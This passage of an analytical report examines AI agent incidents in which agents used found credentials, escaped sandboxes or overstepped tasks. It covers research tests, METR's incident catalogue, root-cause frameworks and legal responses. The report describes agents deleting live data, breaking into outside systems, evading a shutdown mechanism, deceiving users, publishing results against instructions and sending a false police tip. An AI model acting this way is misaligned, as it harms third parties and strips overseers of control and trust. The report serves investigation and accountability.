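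The researchers first tested whether the agent was avoiding work or had misunderstood the job. If it was avoiding work, it should use fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate of workarounds did fall smoothly as they removed errors. If it had misunderstood, the same model should sometimes say that the errors did not need fixing when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never said so.

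The researchers then tested whether the model was hiding anything by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They reasoned that a model that knew it had done wrong would limit the reviewer's view more often after a workaround, but it did not. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledged that the model might have recognised the test or been confused by the choice.

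Investigators could take almost the same steps when an agent uses a key it found. They could make legitimate access easier to get, for instance by having someone answer requests immediately, and see whether the agent uses the key less. They could also describe the situation to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether an agent may use the key. If the answer is no and the agent uses the key anyway, ignorance of the rule is a poor explanation.

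The post also lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. When researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the behaviour disappeared, so they attributed it to confusion.

If a clearer instruction stops an agent's behavior, that doesn't show the agent had thought the behavior was allowed. An employee who takes office stationery home may stop when the manager puts up a notice, even if he already knew it was against the rules. In AISI's test of Astra, a clearer ban nearly eliminated the attacks, but Astra had often considered the limits of its task before crossing them. Testing whether an agent already knew it was crossing a limit therefore requires a separate test from testing whether an instruction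 works. Some agents will also fall between the two definitions, as Mythos 5 did when it accepted that its target might be real and often went ahead anyway.

These experiments require a record complete enough to rerun the incident. The post lists the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time as the minimum, and notes that live outside services may be impossible to reproduce. Outsiders have had what they need to rerun few incidents so far. Crane published the command that deleted PocketOS's data but not the steps before it, and OpenAI has cut off access to the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

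### When the remedy is not the cause

OpenAI's production prompt may work like aspirin, which relieves headaches even though a lack of aspirin does not cause them. If the prompt suppresses a tendency that the model already has, the prompt's absence does not explain where the tendency came from.

The missing prompt was still a but-for cause in the formal sense. Whether to call it the root cause depends largely on what people had reason to expect. Evaluators commonly remove protections to measure a model's full capability, so in July the missing prompt was normal for a test, while the attack was abnormal. If a company left the same prompt out of a product it sold, the omission would be abnormal, and an investigator could reasonably call it the root cause.

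The size of an effect may not carry over between those settings either. OpenAI and AISI both ran tests with safety filters switched off. The comparison between two prompts is still fair, since both groups of runs lack the filters. But in a product, the filters might block most attacks with either prompt, and a hundredfold difference could shrink to almost nothing.

A change can also work for the wrong reason. An agent told not to use keys it finds might stop because it can now tell which keys it is allowed to use, or because it has become so cautious that it gives up whenever a login fails. The count of misused keys would be the same in both cases, but researchers can tell them apart by also counting how many ordinary jobs the agent finishes, including some in which the operator has deliberately left a key for it to use.

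## What collections of incidents show, and how causes could be recorded

Researchers can show in experiments what makes an agent use a key that nobody gave it. To learn how often this happens in real work, somebody has to collect incidents and record the same facts about each one. METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

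### METR's 44 incidents

METR gathered the incidents for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge.

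METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists where the incidents came from. METR saw 18 in its own capability tests, and companies anonymously shared two more. An AI agent found the other 24 by searching public documents, and METR kept every incident that the documents described in enough detail. Anthropic's system cards (the long reports that developers publish about new models) were the source of 21 of those 24, and an OpenAI blog post was the source of the other three.

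METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

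These scores don't show how many incidents involved access that the agent had not been given, and METR's summary doesn't give a total. Some did, since The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* mentions sandbox escapes and privilege escalation (gaining more permissions than one started with). But METR's scale is based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, so an agent that broke out of a sandbox through a software flaw could get the same score as one that used a password from a text file.

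The collection can't show how common any of this is, either. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and picked the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review. It also excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

Comparing developers would be a mistake too, since nearly half of the incidents come from one company's system cards. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents and publishes them all, while another has 60 and publishes three. The catalogue would contain almost seven times as many incidents from the first developer, even though the second had three times as many in total.

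After finding its fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. But a search that starts from internet access would probably miss an agent that used a colleague's key on the company's own network.

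Most of those transcripts may also have contained no readable key. In their database experiment, Kaya and colleagues worked out how often agents use the keys they see. To do the same, a company would have to record the times an agent came across a key and didn't use it, and nobody reports those as incidents.

### How developers classify a found credential

Anthropic and OpenAI treat the search for credentials as model behaviour in their system cards. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the results of a monitor that looks for misbehaviour, including the case in which the model took a service's Slack token. Anthropic saw an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, use low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. In its September assessment, Anthropic cites this as an example of recklessness, one of the two forms of misalignment it found in the break-ins.

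A postmortem about the same events would probably have begun with the credentials. System cards focus on the model's conduct partly because developers write them to describe a model, and there is often no outside victim who wants to know how the intruder got in. In the Slack case, "misconfiguration" would also have been a strained description, because the token was in the settings of the service that used it, which is a normal place for a token.

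Anthropic has moved towards treating its break-ins as evidence of misalignment risk. In July it called them closer to an operational failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic added that its own arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

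Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment in its own chapter and lists sandboxing there as one of the safeguards. This seems right, because a misconfigured sandbox is a failed safeguard, and the report still has to describe the behaviour the sandbox was meant to stop.

In October, Anthropic published further cases, sorted into four kinds of unwanted behaviour. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, these include exploiting simple software flaws, submitting forms the model should not have filled in, and getting around restrictions to reach public data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police website to send a false tip about a murder. Sorting by behaviour makes it easier to see whether a model keeps doing the same thing, but a label such as "submitted a form" doesn't explain why the model did it.

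### What public databases leave out

The AI Incident Database added 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Ezell and colleagues point out that such databases depend on voluntary reports and therefore usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought. Their framework for analysing agent incidents is the most useful one for cases involving found credentials.

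Short entries can also get the cause wrong. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary in which agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic "escaped controlled environments." OpenAI's agents did escape, but Anthropic's were already connected to the internet by mistake. Anyone who used such entries to count escapes would get the wrong total, and might recommend stronger sandboxes for tests that were actually misconfigured.

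Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also complains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have grouped the incidents together although different things failed. Grading by severity does not solve this. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), puts the recent incidents at Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale that runs from 0 to 4. That may help a government decide how worried to be, but incidents with very different causes can share a level. IST also asks for more detail in disclosures.

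### Three classes of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt a standard scheme that aviation investigators use, which runs from an airline's management down to the pilot's error. Their version for AI agents has three classes, which form a chain.

**System factors** stay the same wherever the agent works. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the harness, which the framework calls "scaffolding". One faulty system factor can cause a whole class of incidents, and the developer may struggle to identify it. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem in combination.

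**Contextual factors** are specific to the job: the task definition, the tools the agent had, and the information it could see. A task may be ambiguous, or a tool may be unavailable when the agent needs it.

**Cognitive errors**, the last link in the chain, are flaws in what the agent observed, understood, decided or did.

Ezell and colleagues treat each possible factor as a hypothesis and link it to the evidence that would test it: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Some of this evidence should go into the incident report. Developers and operators should keep the rest, including records too private to publish, and give it to investigators on request.

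### The framework applied to PocketOS

PocketOS is a good test case because its founder published so much about the deletion. The table covers the factors in order, using the public accounts.

| Factor | What the accounts establish | What an investigator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training (system) | Nothing | Whether training rewarded the model for getting around failed logins |
| Prompt and rules (system) | Rules against guessing and against destructive git commands | Any instruction about keys that the agent might find |
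| Harness (system) | Cursor advertised guardrails, and the command still went through | Why no check held the command |
| Task (context) | Routine work in staging, then a credential mismatch | The full request, and whether the agent could easily ask for help |
| Tools (context) | A token made for web domains could also delete volumes | Why the agent could read the file that held it |
| Information (context) | The volume held live data | How PocketOS had labelled the volume and the token |
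| Understanding (cognitive) | The agent later said it had guessed that only staging would be affected | Its reasoning before the deletion |
| Decision (cognitive) | It looked for a token and used the one it found | Whether it recognised that the token was meant for something else |
| Action (cognitive) | The deletion worked as requested | Little |

No single company could fill in the last column, because PocketOS or Cursor probably has the log, only Anthropic can document the training, and Railway knows what the token permitted. Even an honest postmortem by any one of them will have gaps.

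The exposed token is hard to classify. Ezell and colleagues list "excessive tool access" as a contextual factor, but their example is an agent that has extensive privileges on a user's machine, whereas this agent gained its privileges by finding the token. They also list insecure information, but their example is text that hijacks the agent, and a token contains no instructions. They advise putting a doubtful factor wherever it best helps people find a fix. This is practical, but it gives Rasmussen's stop rule another way to affect the findings, because investigators may record the factor they already know how to fix.

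It would be better to add a few specific questions to the form. Who did the service issue the credential to, and for what purpose? What did its scope permit? Was the agent searching for a key, or did it open the file for another reason? Had anyone told it which keys it could use? VERIS, the security industry's vocabulary for incidents, can already record an error and a deliberate act in the same incident, so the part of the form about the agent is what needs improving.

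Other public reports omit much the same facts. OpenAI did not say where its model found the credentials in the Irregular test, and Amazon did not explain why Kiro's request for authorisation failed to stop the deletion. The one good exception is Anthropic, which released the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 published its booby-trapped package. In its summary, the company said that the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors, but not where it got them. Readers can look for the answer in the transcript.

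### METR's questions about the model

On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents like these and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead this work or at least review it.

One group of questions concerns the misbehaviour itself. Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how each agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of the model worked together, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. If the agent had used a key it found, they could test that last question by replacing a key that reads one file with one that controls the whole system, then checking whether the agent uses it just as readily.

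The other group of questions concerns origins: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would reliably remove the cause. These are hard to answer even for the developer. Anthropic found Mythos 5's biased reasoning in records of its training runs, but the reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training exercises did not directly reward it.

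To answer such questions, outsiders would need to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would need complete transcripts or the original environments, interviews with staff, and permission to have an AI model search the training records for similar behaviour. METR says retraining a model without part of its data, to see what changes, would also help. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts. Its own inquiry at OpenAI was much narrower than a full one.

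Most of these questions are about the model, just as most of a security team's questions are about the key. METR's focus is understandable because it evaluates models, but an investigator who asked only METR's questions would learn a lot about why an agent searched for a credential and very little about who left it readable or why its scope was so wide. A full account of a found-credential case also needs Ezell and colleagues' contextual factors.

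### The inquiry at Anthropic

METR had not published a report on its inquiry into Anthropic's four break-ins by 23 November 2026, judging by *Updates*, its list of publications. Anthropic announced the inquiry on 9 September, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* gives the terms. The agreement runs for eight weeks, which would have ended on 4 November if counted from the announcement, and the two sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information.

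Two other METR publications about Anthropic appeared in the meantime, and readers could easily mistake either for the result of the inquiry into the break-ins. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal August report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, though the reviewers say that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. METR's report of 5 November is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and is separate from the inquiry, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

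Anthropic's terms already include the transcripts and interviews that METR asked for in July. The company's summary doesn't mention running the models or searching the training records, although it presents its list as examples. If METR can't do either, it may be able to describe what the agents did and thought but not trace the behaviour to the models' training.

### A requirement that nobody mentioned

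OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In July 2026 it published an account of an internal model that misbehaved during long tasks. The Foretellix CTO Blog (2026), whose author spent decades checking the designs of chips and self-driving vehicles, criticised that account for never mentioning the Spec.

In the incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, where anyone can read them. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then submitted its results publicly.

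The model broke two provisions of the Spec: an explicit instruction from the party in charge outranks one that comes with the task material, and a model that is unsure should ask before doing something costly or irreversible. OpenAI's account describes a fix, training the model to remember its instructions better on long tasks, but does not connect the failure to either provision. The Foretellix CTO Blog explains that in safety engineering, it is a classic warning sign when a requirement existed, the tests missed a breach of it, and the public explanation never refers to it.

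The author qualified this a few days later, noting that OpenAI had published tests for the Model Spec and linked them to individual clauses, which was better practice than he had assumed. The general clause on whose instructions come first had 47 test prompts, but there were none for the clause on when a user implicitly authorizes instructions in outside material, or for the two clauses on confirming before an irreversible action. OpenAI says it tests agents with internal evaluations, so it may have tested these clauses without publishing the tests.

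An agent may find a key in a project's setup notes, next to a line explaining how to use it. The clause on outside material has to settle questions such as whether those notes count as the operator's permission to use the key.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had already misbehaved. The blog instead recommends systematically varying where an instruction comes from, whether the action can be undone, and how far into the task the conflict arises. Developers could use the same method to test how an agent handles keys it finds, by varying who owns the key, whether a note invites its use, and how long the agent has been stuck.

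### Judging an agent against a written rule

Hitchcock and Knobe found that people tend to pick the abnormal condition as the cause. After a database has disappeared, almost anything the agent did can look abnormal. A rule the developer published before the incident gives investigators a standard that does not depend on hindsight or on what the developer later says it expected.

It also lets them locate the failure more precisely. If no rule covered found keys, that gap may be the root cause. If a rule existed but nobody tested it, the developer has to improve its tests. If the model passed the tests and then broke the rule during real tasks, the tests probably differed from those tasks in an important way, perhaps by being much shorter. A postmortem that reports only "the agent used an exposed token" could describe any of these failures.

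A general rule is especially useful when the operator's instructions don't cover what the agent did. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the agent could attack, so an investigator who looked only at the prompts would have little to judge the agent by.

Even with written rules, people can disagree about who is at fault. In 2005 the web had a published rule about safe requests, but programmers still disagreed about whether Google or the websites were at fault for the deleted pages. Developers also write their own rules, and may write them so loosely that their models seldom break them. And breaking a rule doesn't show that the agent knew it was doing so. Showing that takes follow-up tests like those in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*.

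The wording of a rule also affects which incidents it covers. A rule about irreversible actions would cover the museum's agent, which erased three hundred bookings. It might not cover Astra, which only read Slack messages with the token it found, so there was nothing to undo. An investigator needs a rule about the credential itself to judge that case.

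## How law and official inquiries divide responsibility

Computer-crime statutes cover the use of other people's credentials, but legislators wrote them for people. A criminal court needs a defendant who is a person or a company, and it usually has to find that the defendant acted with knowledge or intent. If an agent decided by itself to use a key, there may be no such defendant, even when everyone agrees that the access was forbidden.

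### What the computer-misuse statutes require

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its best-known offence is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information. Other offences cover damage, and some of them apply even if the person caused the damage recklessly or without fault, as long as they intended the access.

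In the Hugging Face incident, the people at OpenAI who started the test wanted the agents to attack a test server, not another company. Many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but a prosecutor cannot charge an AI agent, and what the agents wrote doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI intended.

The closest precedent is probably *United States v. Morris*. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer, partly by guessing passwords, and many of the machines crashed. He argued that he had not meant to do any damage. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute required him to intend the unauthorised access, not the damage. But Morris built his program to enter other people's computers, whereas an operator who asks an agent to find a missing file does not intend unauthorised access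 unless the operator wants the agent to break in or knows that it will.

In Britain, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who causes a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access to a program or data, and who knows at the time that the access is unauthorised. An operator who starts an agent causes a computer to perform a function, and the Act does not require a particular target. But an operator who learns about the break-in only from the logs did not know at the time that the access was unauthorised. Under section 3, on impairing a computer, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the person must still know that the act was unauthorised.

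Charging the company doesn't remove the difficulty, because courts normally judge a company's intentions by those of its staff. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. On that view, an AI agent's written admission that it had no permission does not count as the company's knowledge, but it matters once an employee reads it and lets the agent continue.

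Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His view may affect whether anyone wants a prosecution, but neither statute requires malice, so a researcher who breaks in out of curiosity can be guilty under both.

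Victims can also sue under the US Act, but they have to prove a violation, so intent matters here too. The Act rules out claims for the negligent design of software. A victim would therefore have to use a different area of law to argue that a developer had carelessly trained its model to look for keys.

### Why a readable key is not permission

The owner's carelessness does not authorise anyone to use the key. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), David Nosal had left a recruitment firm, which then cancelled his access to its database. Former colleagues working with him got in with the login of his old assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to it. The appeals court held that the access was without authorization, because only the firm could give permission, even to someone with a working password. If an employee can't authorise others to use her password by willingly sharing it, she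 doesn't do so by leaving it in a file by mistake.

The same court said in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that the Act probably does not cover pages that anyone can view without logging in. Reading a token in a public dataset therefore probably does not break this law, but using the token to get past a login might.

Section 17 of the British Act makes access unauthorised if the person neither controls that kind of access nor has consent from someone who does. It makes no exception for systems that are easy to enter. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords held that permission to view some customers' accounts did not cover other customers' accounts.

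US law treats misuse of granted access more leniently than access without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the information was open to him and his reason for looking it up didn't matter. An agent that misuses access its operator gave it may therefore fall outside the Act.

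The PocketOS case is hard to classify. Nobody meant the agent to use the token, but Railway had issued it to PocketOS, and PocketOS was entitled to delete its own data. It would be odd to say that PocketOS's agent broke into PocketOS's account. An investigator can call this found access, but a court might treat it as a customer damaging its own property.

### Negligence and the act in between

Negligence law doesn't require intent. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. A defendant may reply that somebody else's later act was the real cause, and Hart and Honoré's account of deliberate acts applies to that argument.

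Under section 448 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a third person's intentional wrong or crime normally relieves the careless party of liability, even if the carelessness created the opportunity. The exception is when the careless party should have realised that someone might take that opportunity. Under section 449, if the likelihood of the later act is what made the conduct careless, that act does not relieve the careless party of liability, "whether innocent, negligent, intentionally tortious, or criminal".

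US courts faced a similar problem with car keys. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had left her key in the ignition was not liable when a thief took the car and injured a motorcyclist. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, it upheld liability for a two-ton truck left overnight with its keys in a rough part of town. The truck was more dangerous than a car, and its theft was easier to predict. By this reasoning, responsibility for an exposed credential would depend partly on what it gives access to and where its owner left it.

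The CISA contractor who put keys to government cloud accounts in a public repository resembles the truck's driver. Posting the keys was careless precisely because a stranger might misuse them, so section 449 would apply whether the stranger was a criminal or somebody's AI agent. The Hugging Face users are more like the woman with the car. They should have expected somebody to misuse their accounts, but they could hardly have expected agents to use the tokens to attack the whole company through flaws in its software.

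Section 448 refers to a third "person", which an AI agent is not. This probably makes little difference, because under Section 449 even an innocent later act does not excuse the earlier party, and a court could also attribute the agent's act to its operator.

In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued a hotel group over weak computer security, including easily guessed passwords, after hackers stole guests' card details. A federal appeals court let the case proceed. It used section 449 in holding that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even when its own conduct was not the most immediate cause.

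Section 449 would deny the operator the same excuse, even if a court treated the agent as a separate actor. If an operator releases an agent knowing that it searches for other people's keys, the release is careless because of that hazard. A British court might reach the same result through *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). In that case, young offenders escaped from the officers responsible for supervising them and damaged a yacht, and the House of Lords held that the officers could owe its owner a duty of care.

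The main dispute would then be whether the operator took reasonable precautions. US judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Suppose the museum's agent meets 200 failed logins a year and uses somebody else's key in 1% of them, and one such use in ten causes a loss of $20,000. The expected loss is 200 × 0.01 × 0.1 × $20,000, or $4,000 a year. The operator then looks careless if it left out an instruction not to use found keys, which is free to add, assuming the instruction works, but not if it refused to spend $50,000 a year on human approval of every action.

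The developer is much more likely than the museum to know these rates. The developer's published tests could therefore be the best evidence against it, which is unfortunate if that risk discourages developers from publishing.

Many US courts also reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, as opposed to injury or property damage. Courts disagree about whether lost data counts as property, so a company that loses a day's bookings may have no negligence claim even if everyone involved was careless.

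### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, defendants in California who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule is in section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which was added by AB 316. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025.

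This covers both the operator and the developer, so neither can argue that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation. Under the statute, a plaintiff must still prove the case, and the defendant may dispute causation and foreseeability or point to the fault of others. An operator could argue in a California court that a stranger carelessly exposed the key, but not that the agent's choice to use it frees the operator from liability.

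The statute bars a defence based on the agent's choice, but it does not stop a plaintiff from using the same facts. Evidence that an agent often looks for keys when it gets stuck helps to show that the harm was foreseeable, so a postmortem that records the agent's decision may hurt the company that wrote it.

### What contracts can settle

Contracts often matter more than negligence law in cases like PocketOS's, where the companies had agreed terms before the loss. Software suppliers' standard terms usually make customers responsible for activity under their accounts, promise little about how well the service will work, and limit what the supplier has to pay if the service fails. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, made users responsible for all activity under their accounts and capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 and the user's last 12 months of payments for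 the service. Business customers sign different agreements, and suppliers revise their terms often.

A clause about account activity suits a service provider well because it applies no matter who acted. If an agent uses a customer's token, the provider can point out that the request came from the customer's account, without arguing about whether the agent found the token or received it. The company that sells the agent has more difficulty with such a clause, because the customer can reply that the seller's own product made the decision. The seller will then rely on its disclaimers and liability cap.

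Courts do not always enforce such terms, and the terms can bind only those who accepted them. A company whose password an agent finds on the public internet usually has no agreement with the agent's operator or developer.

### The Australian review of the Medicare access

Australia's inquiries have gone furthest, although the incident apparently involved no exposed credential. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI told officials its agent had used no account or password. OpenAI said this in an email among documents tabled in parliament on 23 November. The case still shows how a government handles unauthorised access that no human ordered.

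OpenAI has admitted most of the basic facts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model accessed non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June. The company learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by writing to a public email address. On 6 October, OpenAI's Jason Kwon apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney.

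Kwon told the committee that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that OpenAI should have given notice much sooner. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also suggested Australian organisations put more into website safeguards. That is sensible advice, but the victims would have to add those safeguards, which would not change OpenAI's agents.

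People disagreed from the start about whether OpenAI had committed a crime. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said a government review would examine whether the company could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports opposition to OpenAI's claim that the breach was accidental.

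Australia's Criminal Code, like the British Act, generally requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. But its rule for companies is unusually broad. A company can be at fault for a crime if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the crime. A prosecutor might argue that a company had such a culture if it kept rewarding its AI agents for getting around obstacles. That would be a new use of the rule, and it would depend on what the company knew about the agents' training.

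On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it did not release the findings or the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, which may be right, but nobody has published a finding to that effect. The federal police said they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the legal question remains open.

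A second article, HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*, says the agency's security fell short of current best practice. Without the report, readers cannot check how much this contributed.

The recommendations mostly concern AI companies. Under them, the government would consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. It would also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 similarly makes a company guilty if somebody bribes on its behalf, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

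Such an offence would close the gap in the computer-misuse statutes, because a prosecutor would need to prove only that the precautions were poor, not that anybody intended the break-in. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". The offence is still only an option, and The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

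### The two American inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission can also act without proving criminal intent, because its main statute forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

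The FTC has since demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests that it may compare what the companies told customers with what their agents did. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November, and an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

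The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting by themselves. This helps him argue that companies must answer for their products, but it oversimplifies the Hugging Face attack, which many of the agents recognised as outside their instructions. Ferguson doesn't need to claim that the agents followed instructions, since a company can be responsible for a product that goes beyond its instructions.

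Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry concerns what OpenAI's staff knew. On 9 September he sent the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he called it "reckless" to continue testing after OpenAI had detected rogue behaviour. OpenAI replied publicly that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

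Hawley's accusation goes further than the inquiry he cites. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that Wijk and colleagues did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's report supports a narrower version of the accusation, since its on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test need not stop. But the attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away, and whether the advice was reckless depends on what the staff should have expected the agents to do next. Hawley's letter cannot establish that.

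### Why liability does not identify the repair

A court decides whether one party owes another something, and it considers only the parties and claims before it. PocketOS's car-rental customers had dealt with PocketOS, so they would probably sue it first. But Railway made one of the most useful repairs by delaying deletions by 48 hours, and only Anthropic could retrain the model.

Courts and engineers also need different amounts of certainty. A civil court usually has to find that a cause was more likely than not, and a criminal court has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. An engineer can sensibly fix something that has only a 10% chance of having contributed, if the fix takes little work. A developer might therefore win in court and still have good reason to change its model.

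Where courts compare fault, they divide it into shares that add up to 100%. A jury might give the museum 60%, the ticket company 25% and the developer 15%. The causes don't divide this way, because removing any one of the five conditions would have saved the bookings. The developer's 15% is a judgement about fairness, so it doesn't mean that retraining the model would prevent 15% of such losses.

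US evidence law has a rule that separates the question of what to fix from the question of who was at fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff may not use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. Without the rule, companies might delay repairs for fear that they would be used as evidence against them. But many courts apply the rule only to the repair and admit the investigation report that led to it. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to fix its agent quietly and publish a postmortem that focuses on the exposed key.

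In principle, liability can encourage the right repair. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party is usually the key's owner when the problem is one exposed key, but probably the developer when it is a habit shared by every copy of a model.

If only the operator is liable, the developer may never bear any of the loss. Suppose 1,000 operators each lose $5,000 a year because their agents use exposed keys, and the developer could end these losses by spending $1 million on training. The training would save the operators $5 million in its first year, but no single operator would pay $1 million to avoid losing $5,000. They would have to bargain together, move to another model, or persuade the developer to accept some of the liability in its contracts. Until they do, each operator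 will probably revoke the key it knows about and tell its agent not to use others.
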